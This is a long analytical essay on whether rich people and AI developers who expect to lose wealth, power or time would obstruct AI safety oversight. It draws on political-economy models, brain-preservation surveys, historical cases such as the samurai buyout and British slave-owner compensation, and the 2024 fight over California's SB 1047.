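One proposal is for governments or donors to fund research into brain preservation, also known as cryonics or biostasis, so that people who die during a delay might still benefit from later medicine. After a patient dies, technicians use chemicals, extreme cold or both to stop the brain from decaying, then store it in the hope that future doctors can revive the person. If this worked, dying people would have less to lose by waiting for safer AI.

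The scientific case for brain preservation rests on the idea that long-term memories are stored in the brain's physical structure and don't depend on continuous activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, notes that surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and that these patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. It also cites experiments on frozen worms and slices of rabbit brain. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) reports that worms kept learned behaviour after freezing and revival, but adds that nobody has independently replicated the result. The worm has about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. It remains unresolved whether structure alone preserves memory and identity.

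The researcher who made the proposal cites two surveys that he and his colleagues ran. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain could in theory supply enough information for a working digital copy with the original's long-term memories. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) asked 334 American doctors how likely it was that an ideally preserved brain would keep enough information that revival might one day be possible. Their median estimate was 25.5%.

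Both figures are conditional on excellent preservation, so neither is the chance that a preserved person will wake up. The doctors had to imagine that scans and biopsies had found the brain intact down to its synapses. In practice, technicians can't legally start until a doctor has declared the patient dead, and the brain deteriorates in the meantime. Someone must also keep the brain safe, invent a method of revival, and choose to use it. The neuroscientists' median estimate for the first digital copy of a human brain was around 2125.

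Respondents also disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. The neuroscientists' estimates of the chance that anyone could recover memories from a preserved brain clustered around 10% and 75%. Among the doctors, 47% found eventual revival implausible and 28% found it plausible. Only 7% to 12% of the invited neuroscientists took part, and one of the three researchers has a stake in the subject because he works for the European Biostasis Foundation.

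Even if the doctors' figure is right, it would help only modestly. The 80-year-old has a 5% chance of dying during a year's delay. If preservation gave him a 25% chance of coming back after a successful launch, his effective risk from waiting would fall to 3.75%. He would then need the delay to cut the risk of catastrophe by 3.1 percentage points instead of 4.2. To be as willing to wait as the 40-year-old, he would need to be 96% sure that preservation would work.

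Rich people can already pay for preservation, but few do. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that organisations have preserved several hundred people worldwide and signed up thousands more. Bostrom said in replies online that current methods might be good enough but that the social obstacles seemed formidable. He thought people would more readily take medicines that slow ageing, although progress on these has been slow.

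Medicines that slow ageing would make delay more acceptable. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they would face in a ten-year wait today. A regulator could encourage the development of these medicines by allowing specialised medical AI while holding back the most capable general systems. An 82-year-old who wanted only to live longer would then have less reason to fight the regulator, though an investor in the general systems would have as much reason as before.

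## When do likely losers obstruct rather than bargain?

When a change makes a society richer overall, the winners can pay the losers to accept it and still come out ahead. Suppose AI cuts the value of a payroll company by $1.9 billion but adds trillions to the country's wealth. The winners could cover the owner's whole loss with a tiny share of their gains. Oversight could work the same way. If a six-month safety test is worth $50 billion to the public and costs a developer $5 billion, the public could pay the developer to accept it.

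The political Coase theorem holds that if bargaining had no costs, people should agree on efficient policies however they divide power among themselves (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014, *The Political Coase Theorem*). A rich person who could wreck such a policy would then ask for payment instead of wrecking it.

It is hard to compensate people who lose from safety rules, because a test that prevents a disaster brings in no money to pay them with. Bargains with losers are also difficult more generally, because the loser usually has to give way first and collect the payment later, when the winners may have no reason to pay.

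### Losing money and losing power

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) disputes a common explanation for why some societies reject better technology, which is that "economic losers", the people who would lose money from it, block it. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, were economic losers, but they failed to stop the machines. And a group strong enough to keep a technology out could usually let it in and tax the gains.

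Acemoglu and Robinson argue that change is mainly obstructed by political losers, people who have power now and expect the change to take it away. Economic losers without power can't block the change, and people who are sure of staying in power don't need to.

In their model, a monopolist controls the government, and a rival has a better way to make the same product. The monopolist can pay to keep the rival out, or let it in and tax it. Letting it in makes the monopolist more likely to lose power, and without power it can't tax anyone.

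Suppose, using invented numbers, that the monopolist's business earns 10, taxing citizens brings in 20, and taxing the rival would bring in 16. Suppose also that the monopolist has a 90% chance of keeping power if it blocks the rival. Blocking is then worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, minus the cost of blocking.

If the monopolist would still have a 90% chance of keeping power after letting the rival in, doing so is worth 0.9 × (20 + 16) = 32.4. It would let the rival in, even though its own business would disappear. If that chance fell to 50%, letting the rival in would be worth only 18, and the monopolist would pay up to 10 to prevent it. Since it would lose its business in both cases, its choice changes only because the threat to its power is greater.

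By this reasoning, a billionaire whose index fund grows eightfold might still obstruct AI if he expected politicians to stop needing his donations. The payroll owner might not obstruct it if she were sure her friends in Congress would compensate her.

Unlike a government, a billionaire can't tax an AI company, though he may know several senators. A few friendly legislators may be enough to kill a bill, whereas a compensation scheme needs a majority. So people who expect to lose only money might block a change because they can't get paid for accepting it.

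There is some evidence that likely losers obstruct new technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, studied how 20 technologies spread through 23 countries over two centuries. They expected lobbies mainly to resist a technology that competes with a similar older one, because the older one has owners to defend it. Political institutions that make it easier or harder to put up barriers had a significantly larger effect on the spread of such technologies. Economic losers may therefore delay a technology for years, even if they seldom stop it for good.

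### Why half-secure elites resist most

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), Acemoglu and Robinson later modeled what they call the political replacement effect. A new technology or institution makes the country richer, so a ruler can collect more tax. But the change may also make him easier to replace, for instance by enriching his rivals or causing unrest in places where he has few troops. He may block it to keep his position, even though everyone else would gain from it.

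The ruler first decides whether to adopt the change. Everyone then learns how costly it would be to replace him, and the citizens decide whether to do so. The ruler's choice depends on three numbers:

- *α* is how much the change multiplies output, so 1.1 means a 10% gain.
- *μ* is how entrenched the ruler is. At zero, he has no advantage over a challenger.
- *γ* is how many times larger his advantage is if he blocks the change.

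His chance of keeping power is ½ + *μ* if he adopts the change and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) if he blocks it. The last term is there because citizens are readier to replace a ruler who denies them the gain. If either formula gives a result above 1 or below 0, the model uses 1 or 0 instead. He adopts the change if

*α* × (chance of keeping power if he adopts) ≥ (chance of keeping power if he blocks).

The table applies this to a change that raises output by 10%, with *γ* set at 3. A value of 1 means certain rule over the current economy.

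| Entrenchment (*μ*) | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The weakest ruler adopts the change because citizens would probably throw him out otherwise. The most entrenched ruler adopts it because he will almost certainly still be in power to enjoy the gains. The ruler in the middle is safe only without the change, so he blocks it. With these numbers, rulers block the change when *μ* is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

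Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some European elites resisted industrialisation and others didn't. *Testing the political replacement effect* (Navarra and colleagues, 2012) reports that data on 102 countries from 1980 to 2005 fit the model's prediction that the effect of political competition on economic reform changes direction. But the test concerned governments deciding on market reforms, and private investors may behave differently.

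A larger gain makes blocking less attractive. No ruler in the table would block a change that doubled output, because even the weakest would have a 50% chance of keeping something worth twice as much. Advanced AI might do far more than double output, so the model could seem to predict that elites will welcome it.

However, the model assumes that a ruler values his second billion as much as his first. Someone who can already buy almost anything may care little about becoming ten times richer but a great deal about losing his influence. Acemoglu and Robinson also show that rulers block more often when part of what they enjoy doesn't grow with the economy. A rich donor's access to the president might be a modern example.

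Foreign threats have the opposite effect in the model, because a country that falls behind risks invasion. Fear of China might therefore lead American elites to accept AI even if they dislike what it is doing to their position, and to oppose rules that slow it down.

### A promise of 60 against a holding of 30

Suppose an incumbent has 30 and can veto a change. Its supporters promise her 60 if she lets it through, but if they break the promise, she gets nothing.

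If the chance that they keep it is *p*, accepting is worth 60*p* on average, while a free veto that always works is worth 30. She should therefore accept only if *p* is above one half. If she thinks the chance is 40%, she will veto a change that could have doubled her wealth.

A veto that costs her *c* is worth only 30 − *c*, so she should accept if

*p* > (30 − *c*) / 60.

If lawyers, lobbyists and bad publicity cost her 6, the threshold falls to 40%. If the veto also has only a 70% chance of working, and she ends up with nothing when it fails, it is worth 0.7 × 30 − 6 = 15. She should then accept if the promise has more than a 25% chance of being good.

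She may therefore accept a promise that is no more trustworthy if she would lose more by obstructing, if obstruction is less likely to work, or if a broken promise would hurt her less. If she lost nothing by vetoing but could keep 10 whatever happened, she would accept whenever the chance of the promise being kept was above 40%.

These figures assume that she cares only about her average result. A cautious person would want better odds before risking everything. If she valued wealth by its square root, a standard way to represent caution, the threshold for a free veto would rise from 50% to about 71%.

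### Why sincere promises can fail

The incumbent faces a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break its promise. The standard account is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War kills people and destroys property, so there is always a settlement both sides should prefer to fighting. Fearon asks what stops them from reaching it.

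One answer concerns a country whose rival is growing stronger. The rival can promise to make no new demands, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong enough to break it. The declining country may attack while it still has a chance. According to Fearon, it attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects an invasion.

This can happen even if neither country is greedy or dishonest. In Fearon's model, each understands the other's motives perfectly. An AI company's chief executive might likewise be sincere when he offers a group of property owners a tenth of future profits for supporting his licence. But the owners can foresee today that in ten years, he or his successor will have shareholders who want the money and will no longer need the owners' support.

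*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the main obstacle to a bargain is how fast power shifts. Bargains fail when the shift in a single period is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In a simple version of the model with patient countries, if war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, the declining country will attack when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

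If the same shift took place in many small steps, the rising side could make a small concession at each step, while the other side could still punish it for refusing. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars as well as in relations between countries. If AI took 40 years to make old fortunes politically unimportant, their owners could bargain repeatedly, but if it took two years, they might have only one chance to stop the change.

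Fearon notes that a rising country can avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Giving worried elites voting shares while they still have influence would be a similar step.

A little extra reassurance may not help. Galiani and colleagues tested commitment problems in a laboratory game and found that players did better when they had more ways to bind themselves, but only large improvements made a significant difference. Players also cooperated more than the theory predicted when commitment was weak, and less when it was strong. If rich people behave similarly, some will trust a promise that nobody can enforce, and others will reject a fairly safe one.

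Some losses are also hard to compensate. Fearon considers whether wars might occur because the prize, such as a throne, can't be divided. He doubts that this is common, because countries can usually offer something else. Powell adds that they could draw lots. Neither solution would help an 82-year-old who expects to die before a licensing delay ends. Money paid after his death wouldn't compensate him, though he might accept a faster route for new medicines.

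### How a few people can outweigh millions

An obstructive minority matters only if it can defeat everyone else. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why it often can. People who share an interest don't automatically work for it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they help.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $2 billion and be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $34 billion and the developers would lose $10 billion. For one developer, spending $100 million on lobbying pays off if it raises the chance of defeating the rule by more than five percentage points. A citizen who spends an afternoon writing to Congress has only $100 at stake and will almost certainly make no difference.

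In a later encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson points out that no major country has a consumer organisation that most consumers belong to. Large groups can organise if they reward members or punish those who stay out. A doctors' association, for example, can offer its members insurance and journals. But this is usually easier for people who are already well placed than for the poor or the unemployed.

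The theory suggests that AI developers are a greater danger to oversight than rich people who feel left out. There are only a few leading developers, and they often want the same thing from a law. The excluded rich are more numerous and have less in common. A retired founder in Florida, a foreign investor and an office landlord would struggle to agree on a single demand, and each might hope the others would pay for the campaign.

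One important exception, Olson observes, is that the group member with the most at stake may act alone while the others benefit for free. If the retired founder believes a delay will kill him, he might spend $500 million fighting it without asking anyone to share the cost.

The public doesn't always lose, either. Oliver and Marwell (1988) object in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. Women and Black Americans have built much larger movements in the United States than small groups such as Armenian Americans have. A demonstration needs only a minimum number of committed people, and a large population is more likely to contain them. If a few hundred thousand Americans cared intensely about AI safety, they could demonstrate even if the other 340 million didn't take part.

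### Would excluded people fight AI or the rules?

The political replacement effect gives powerful people a reason to resist whatever change threatens their position. Acemoglu and Robinson's model covers new institutions as well as new technologies, so the threatening change could be AI, oversight of AI, or both. Feeling excluded doesn't by itself determine which of these they resist. The predictions in the table are inferences from the theory, not findings.

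| Who | What threatens them | Rules they might want | Rules they might fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of firms that AI displaces | AI itself | Bans on using AI in their industry, or a long pause | Rules that certify AI products as safe to sell |
| Investors and developers whom a licensing scheme shuts out | The limit on who may take part | Open licensing, with the same tests for everyone | A small, fixed number of licences |
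| Rich people with no say in AI companies | The companies' growing power | Oversight by officials who will listen to them | Oversight by officials whom they can't influence |
| People who expect to die soon | Delay | Quick tests and early access to medicines | Moratoriums and slow approvals |
| AI founders with voting control | Oversight | Rules that keep out new competitors | Outside power to stop a product or a training run |

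The payroll owner would probably support a ban on automated payroll services, although the ban would do little for safety. She might lose interest in it once she sold the company and bought AI shares.

An investor shut out by a licensing scheme objects to the limit on how many developers can operate. If the government allowed any developer that passed the tests to operate, he might drop his objection and not oppose the tests.

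A rich person with no say over AI could support oversight or resist it. If he has friends in government, he might prefer that officials make the decisions rather than AI companies that ignore him. But if the agency is independent and refuses to meet donors, oversight gives him no more say than he had before.

Exclusion therefore most clearly leads people to resist safety rules themselves when they are short of time, though they resist only the rules that cause delay.

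AI founders are the hardest case for the idea that exclusion is the main problem, because they have the shares, the votes and the best information. Strict oversight would take away some of their control, so Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts strong resistance from the people who are benefiting most from AI.

Owners threatened by AI should be most influential before their losses arrive, provided they see them coming. The payroll owner can finance a campaign only while she is still rich. If she notices the danger after AI has taken most of her customers, she will be an economic loser with little power to block anything.

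### What would reveal the motive?

When opponents of oversight want a share of AI's profits, feeling left out and wanting money overlap as motives. The most important question for policy is whether giving them a share would end their opposition.

A lottery for an AI company's shares would test this better than comparing shareholders with other rich people. That comparison wouldn't settle the question, because people who already like AI companies are more likely to buy their shares. If a company had far more applicants for its shares than it could satisfy and drew names to decide who got them, researchers could compare the winners' later political donations with the losers'. The winners should oppose oversight less than the losers if exclusion drives the opposition, and more if profit does. The shares would have to be a large enough part of a person's fortune to affect their behaviour.

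Seeing which concessions people accept would also help identify their motives. Someone protecting profits should settle for enough money. Someone who resents having no control might refuse non-voting shares but accept a vote. Someone who fears dying before the benefits arrive might ask for an exemption for medical research.

The most convincing evidence would come from people who act against their financial interests. For example, a licensing scheme that kept out new competitors might raise existing AI companies' share prices. If an elderly shareholder fought the scheme anyway because it would delay new medicines, profit couldn't easily explain his choice.

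People may also misstate their motives during a negotiation. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each side knows things the other doesn't, such as how willing it is to fight, and can gain by misrepresenting them. If a government offered AI shares to rich people who felt left out, those who only wanted profit would have a reason to say they felt left out too. Private messages made public in a lawsuit would be better evidence of rich people's motives than their speeches.

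Even a refusal would be hard to interpret. A billionaire who turned down a promise of future shares might not want them, or he might doubt he would ever get them. Giving him the shares immediately would help show which. If he then stopped opposing the rule, he had probably doubted the promise, but if he took the shares and kept opposing it, exclusion from wealth was probably not his reason.

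## What have threatened elites done in the past?

No established elite has yet lost its wealth or power to advanced AI, so the best evidence of how rich people might react comes from earlier elites who expected to lose theirs. Some blocked new technologies, some rebelled, and others accepted the change in return for payment.

### Rulers who feared railways

Emperor Francis I of Austria refused plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". High officials shared his fear of industry, because they thought factories would create a class of workers who would spread revolutionary ideas. Austria did not get its first steam railway until after Francis died in 1835. In Russia, the finance minister, Count Kankrin, rejected railways because they would encourage "frequent and useless travel".

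Acemoglu and Robinson use both countries to illustrate their theory that half-secure rulers are the most likely to block change. They exaggerate the Russian case by counting only one railway line built between 1825 and 1855. Tsar Nicholas I slowed railway building more than he stopped it. Russia opened a short line outside St Petersburg in 1837 and the main line to Moscow in 1851, after he overruled Kankrin.

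The table shows industrial output per person, using figures that Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce. Britain's level in 1900 is set at 100.

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |

The three countries started at about the same level, and the two whose rulers resisted industry fell far behind. But resistance can't be the whole explanation, because Russia's rulers began promoting railways after losing the Crimean War in 1856, and the country was still far behind in 1913. Poor schooling probably held it back too.

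British landowners had as much reason to dislike industry as Russian ones. It enriched businessmen who wanted a say in government, and it eventually reduced the value of land. Yet the British landowners didn't resist it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this was because the landowners felt safe. They controlled the House of Lords, many had money in trade as well as land, and they gave up power slowly, through voting reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Landed gentry still made up most of Parliament into the 1920s.

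The Junkers, Prussia's landed nobles, at first opposed factories in eastern Germany because they feared socialism. After the revolutions of 1848, they allied with the industrialists. They later won tariffs that protected their grain from foreign competition, and Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the upper house of the national legislature, enough to block most laws the Junkers disliked. Once they had these safeguards, they accepted industry. The tariffs made bread more expensive for ordinary Germans.

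Russia's elites were right that industry was a danger to them. It brought a wave of strikes in 1902 and 1903 and helped cause the revolution of 1905. If rich people today think AI will weaken them, they may also be right, in which case reassuring them would do little good.

The rulers of Austria and Russia ran their governments and were resisting a technology, so someone with Francis's fears about AI would probably welcome a regulator with the power to delay it. A closer parallel to elites resisting oversight is the Ottoman Empire, where powerful groups outside the palace fought reforms imposed from above. In 1792 and 1793, Sultan Selim III began to reorganise the army, the tax system and the economy. Religious judges, large landholders and the janissaries, an old and privileged infantry corps, saw the reforms as a threat. In 1807 they joined forces and deposed him. The reforms resumed only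 in 1826, when a later sultan partly defeated the janissaries.

### Japan buys out the samurai

In 1868, a group of low-ranking samurai overthrew Japan's military ruler, the shogun, and set up a central government under Emperor Meiji. They then abolished the privileges of their own class. The samurai were hereditary warriors, most of whom had become officials during two centuries of peace. Their households numbered about 400,000, nearly 5% of the population, and their hereditary stipends took up more than 30% of government spending. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021) describes how the government ended these payments without losing control of the country.

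Japan's government began with the daimyo, the lords who ruled the country's 250 to 300 local states. In 1871 it abolished the states, but let the lords keep their private fortunes and gave them pensions and noble titles. It also assembled an army in case they refused. All of them complied peacefully. More than three-quarters of the states owed more than a year's revenue, so many lords were probably glad to give them up.

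The stipends were harder to end. When the government offered to buy them out in 1873 and 1874, only about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and replaced the remaining stipends with government bonds worth 174 million yen. *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang) sets out the terms, which the table applies to four stipends.

| Yearly stipend | Value of bonds | Yearly interest | Share of stipend replaced |
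|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 yen | 500,000 yen | 25,000 yen | 25% |
| 6,000 yen | 42,000 yen | 2,100 yen | 35% |
| 320 yen | 3,120 yen | 187 yen | 59% |
| 20 yen | 280 yen | 20 yen | 98% |

The richest therefore lost three-quarters of their yearly income, while the poorest lost almost none. But a stipend of 20 yen had never been much to live on, and Yamada reports that the interest was too little for most households. Many people lost their bonds in speculation. The government kept its promise and redeemed all the bonds by 1906, but high inflation soon after the exchange reduced what the fixed payments could buy.

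Four major revolts broke out within a year. The largest was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, in which more than 30,000 former samurai fought the government. Their leader, Saigō Takamori, had helped found the new regime and then left it. The rebellion began in Kagoshima, which had received 13 million yen in bonds, more than any other prefecture except Tokyo, though it also had an unusually large number of samurai. The samurai had grievances besides money. The government had ended their monopoly on military service by introducing conscription in 1873, and in 1876 it banned them from carrying swords.

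Most samurai did not rebel. Even if every rebel in Satsuma came from a different household, fewer than one in ten samurai households took part. Yamada attributes this to the government giving the most capable samurai a place in the new order. About 30% of former samurai found work in the new state, where they at first held nearly 80% of public jobs. Others became teachers or started businesses with government loans. Only 46% of the 342 business projects in one survey did well financially, but the projects gave samurai an alternative to rebelling. More than half of samurai households eventually earned an income from the state or from business.

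The government concentrated on people with money or administrative skills because they could have led an effective revolt. It also cut the land tax in 1877 so that rural landlords wouldn't support the rebels. Yamada can't show that the jobs kept the peace, since there is no similar country that paid its warriors but gave them no work. The samurai may also have stayed quiet because the government had already won one civil war and had a modern army.

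The exchange did free up public money. Basco and Tang report that the government's yearly payments fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million yen afterwards. The bonds also helped create a banking system, because their owners could invest them in new banks. The number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years, and former samurai and nobles provided 76% of the capital. In places with many bonds and good railways, services grew and farming shrank, but Basco and Tang find little effect on economic growth overall.

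People who had never had any privileges bore much of the cost. The land tax was one of the state's main sources of revenue, and tenant farmers did badly under the government's alliance with their landlords. Samurai without money or skills also did badly, because they were no danger to anyone. The old elite kept many of its advantages, and its children did better at school than other people's.

Scholars disagree about why the reforms happened. Acemoglu and Robinson think Japan's rulers modernised because they feared foreign powers, especially after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Yamada objects that many other countries faced similar threats and failed to reform. He thinks the revolution mattered more, because it had taken away the old elite's bargaining power.

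### Britain pays the slave owners

British slave owners had much more bargaining power. They and their allies sat in both houses of Parliament, and planters controlled the assemblies of several Caribbean colonies. When the government proposed to abolish slavery in 1833, it first offered the owners a loan of £15 million. They held out for more, and Parliament gave them £20 million outright, about 40% of what the government spent in a year.

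The Slavery Abolition Act freed about 800,000 people, but Parliament gave them nothing and made most of them keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for up to 45 hours a week. The owners therefore received compensation in labour as well as money. Apprenticeship was supposed to last up to six years, but protests ended it in 1838.

The payment succeeded in ending opposition. A colony's slave owners could collect only after its government had passed satisfactory laws to carry out abolition, so planters had a reason to cooperate, and they didn't revolt. But they might have accepted a smaller payment, because abolition also had other forces behind it. An uprising of enslaved people in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 had made slavery look dangerous to maintain, and electoral reform in 1832 had removed many of the owners' allies from Parliament.

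The payment was unjust because it treated the slave owners as the people who had suffered a loss. The enslaved people had the strongest claim to compensation, but they couldn't vote, lobby or delay the law. About half the money went to absentee owners living in Britain, some already very rich. The Treasury borrowed most of the £20 million, and taxpayers didn't finish repaying the related debt until 2015.

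Any payment meant to end opposition has a similar flaw, because it rewards people according to how much trouble they can cause. If AI companies learned that a government would pay them to accept safety tests, they would have a reason to oppose the next one more loudly.

Slave owners didn't always accept payment to give up slavery. In 1862, Abraham Lincoln proposed federal money for slave states still loyal to the Union if they would abolish slavery gradually. Most of those states' congressmen refused, although the Civil War was already putting slavery at risk. Three years later, slavery was abolished without compensation. The owners may have hoped to keep slavery, distrusted the promise of payment, or cared more about their social position than the money.

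### Do groups shut out of power rebel?

Individual cases can't show how often exclusion leads to resistance, because historians tend to write about the elites who fought. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, avoided this problem by also counting the groups that didn't rebel. With help from nearly a hundred experts, they classified the politically relevant ethnic groups in 155 countries for every year from 1946 to 2005. They considered a group excluded if its leaders had no share of central executive power, such as cabinet seats or senior army posts. They then recorded when armed conflict began between the government and rebels fighting in a group's name, counting only conflicts that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year.

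A conflict began in 0.66% of the years studied for excluded groups, compared with 0.33% for groups that shared power. The figure for all groups in power was 0.23%, but that includes groups that governed alone and so couldn't rebel against the government. Cederman and colleagues found that excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel as groups that shared power, after allowing for differences in group size, past conflict, national income and population.

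Groups that have recently lost power seem even more likely to rebel than groups that lack it. Those whose status had fallen in the previous two years were 5.3 times as likely to rebel as groups in power. Cederman and colleagues suggest that people who have recently lost power are easier to mobilise because they are angry and blame others for the loss. A small amount of control may make rebellion less likely. Groups that governed their own region but had no national power rebelled in 0.24% of years, compared with 0.93% for groups facing active discrimination.

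These results are correlations, and governments may exclude some groups because they already expect trouble from them. Cederman and colleagues also couldn't measure groups' fear of future domination, although it seems to have helped start the wars in Yugoslavia. That fear is the closest equivalent to a rich person's expectation of being left out of AI's benefits.

The results apply only partly to rich individuals. An ethnic group can recruit soldiers, and larger excluded groups were more likely to rebel. Billionaires are few, and they have lawyers, lobbyists and foreign homes, so they seldom need to fight. Exclusion also had the greatest effect in poor countries, where government jobs and services matter most, whereas most AI fortunes are in rich countries. Even excluded groups started no conflict in more than 99% of years, so a similar rate among the rich would mean hardly any resisted in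 a given year. But lobbying is much cheaper and safer than war, so it is probably much more common.

The study's most relevant cases may be the few in which people who already had power turned against a government they belonged to. In Togo, President Eyadéma had long favoured his own ethnic group in the army and administration. Under pressure to democratise, he agreed to share power in 1991. He was still the senior partner, and he and his allies in the army were neither poor nor excluded, but they had less power than before and launched a coup before the year was over.

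*Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (2011) reports that in very unequal societies, both rich and poor ethnic groups fight more often than groups with close to average wealth. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that rebellion is more likely when large parts of the population are excluded from government, but that violent infighting is more likely when many competing elites share power.

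### Do excluded elites build limits or break things?

In *Inequality and Democratization*, Ben Ansell and David Samuels (2014) argue that newly rich people often have more to fear from existing rulers, who can seize their property at will, than from poor voters, who would tax them. Many scholars had assumed that the threat of such taxes made the rich oppose democracy. In Ansell and Samuels's account, merchants and manufacturers have more to lose as trade and industry grow but still have no say in government, so they demand parliaments, votes and courts that can restrain the ruler. In Britain, for example, factory owners and merchants campaigned for the 1832 reform that gave many of them the vote.

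The theory makes the unusual prediction that democracy becomes more likely when incomes grow less equal because a new business class is getting rich. Democracy should become less likely when a few families own most of the land, because those families usually control the state already. Ansell and Samuels found both patterns in data covering many countries since the nineteenth century, but the figures for early periods are rough, and national inequality is only an indirect sign of who feared whom.

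If they are right, rich people who feel left out of AI might support limits on AI companies and on any government that controls them, such as independent courts, published rules and outside audits. But limits on government can also hamper a regulator. A strong guarantee against seizure, for instance, could help an AI company fight an order to shut down a dangerous data centre. And people who want limits for their own protection may stop pushing for them once they are safe, as many British merchants did after 1832, when most working men still couldn't vote.

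Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, argues in *Ages of Discord* (2016) and *End Times* (2023) that societies become unstable when too many people compete for too few positions of power, a condition he calls elite overproduction. He says some of the losers become "counter-elites", who use their money, education and connections to turn angry citizens against the government. One of his examples is Hong Xiuquan, who repeatedly failed China's civil service examination and later led the Taiping Rebellion, in which at least 20 million people died.

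Turchin estimates the pressure towards instability by multiplying three quantities:

popular distress × competition among elites × weakness of the state's finances.

Peter Turchin's model of political instability multiplies popular distress, competition among elites and the financial weakness of the government. In his model, surplus elites therefore matter little where ordinary people are content, but become dangerous where people are poor and the government is short of money. For the United States, he measures popular distress partly by wages relative to the size of the economy, and competition among elites partly by the numbers of lawyers and very rich households. In 2010 he predicted that American instability would peak around 2020. The riots and disputed election of 2020 made the prediction famous.

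Critics object mainly that the theory is too easy to fit to events that have already happened. Nobody can count surplus elites directly, so Turchin has to choose substitute measures, and a different choice might give a different result. For example, more lawyers could mean more frustrated would-be politicians or more demand for contracts. One country's history also has too few waves of unrest to test a theory of cycles. His records of American political violence show peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and almost any theory with several adjustable parts could match three peaks. The forecast for 2020 is better evidence because he made it in advance, but it was only one forecast, and he hadn't predicted the pandemic.

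AI might still create many people of the kind Turchin describes. A 35-year-old lawyer whose profession has disappeared, or the heir to a bankrupt payroll company, would have an education, contacts and a grievance.

The two accounts may apply to different people. Ansell and Samuels describe people who are getting richer, and so have property that good laws would protect. Turchin's counter-elites have lost their position or never won the one they expected, and have less to lose from disorder. The finding that ethnic groups rebel most often after losing power fits this distinction, though nobody has tested it on rich individuals.

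### Where the cases agree and conflict

In most of these cases, elites cared about their political position as well as their money. British landowners and the Junkers accepted industry while they still had the power to protect themselves, whereas some samurai took up arms even though the government had replaced part of their income. This pattern fits Acemoglu and Robinson's distinction between economic and political losers, but they chose several of the cases to illustrate the distinction, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

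The cases conflict on whether money is enough to make elites give way. British slave owners accepted abolition in return for cash and a few more years of unpaid labour from the people they had enslaved. Most samurai gave way after receiving bonds and, in many cases, jobs, but tens of thousands rebelled. American slave owners turned down compensation, and slavery was later abolished without it. The strength of the government may explain part of the difference. Japan's government could defeat those who refused, while British slave owners could delay abolition and so got a better price.

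Removing an elite's power slowly gives it less reason to resist but more time to do so. Britain's landowners gave up power over a century, which made each loss easier to accept. Japan, by contrast, abolished the samurai's privileges in less than ten years, before the samurai could organise across the old borders between states.

None of these elites fought a safety rule because they thought it would shorten their lives. History therefore offers some guidance on people who fear losing wealth or control to AI, but almost none on people who fear dying before its benefits arrive.

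## How have wealthy actors fought over AI rules?

Since 2024, rich Americans have fought openly over AI rules, so their words and spending can be compared with what they stood to gain. Besides exclusion and profit, they may be motivated by a sincere belief that a rule would do good or harm, whoever bears the burden. These motives often overlap. An investor may think a rule is bad for the country, know it is bad for his shares, and resent that nobody consulted him.

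### Musk and California's safety bill

The first big fight was over California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it was too broad and could stifle innovation.

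In August 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass the bill, though he called the decision tough. He added that he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years. The bill would have covered xAI, an AI developer he owned, so his support is some evidence against the idea that rich people simply oppose whatever costs them money.

Musk may have had a less direct profit motive, because the bill would also have bound OpenAI, which was well ahead of xAI at the time. He had helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and renewed a lawsuit against it three weeks earlier. If he felt excluded from control of the company, that gave him a reason to want more oversight.

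Belief still best explains Elon Musk's position, because he was warning about AI long before he owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. But he doesn't support every rule. In July 2025 xAI accepted the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers and rejected the rest, which covers transparency and copyright.

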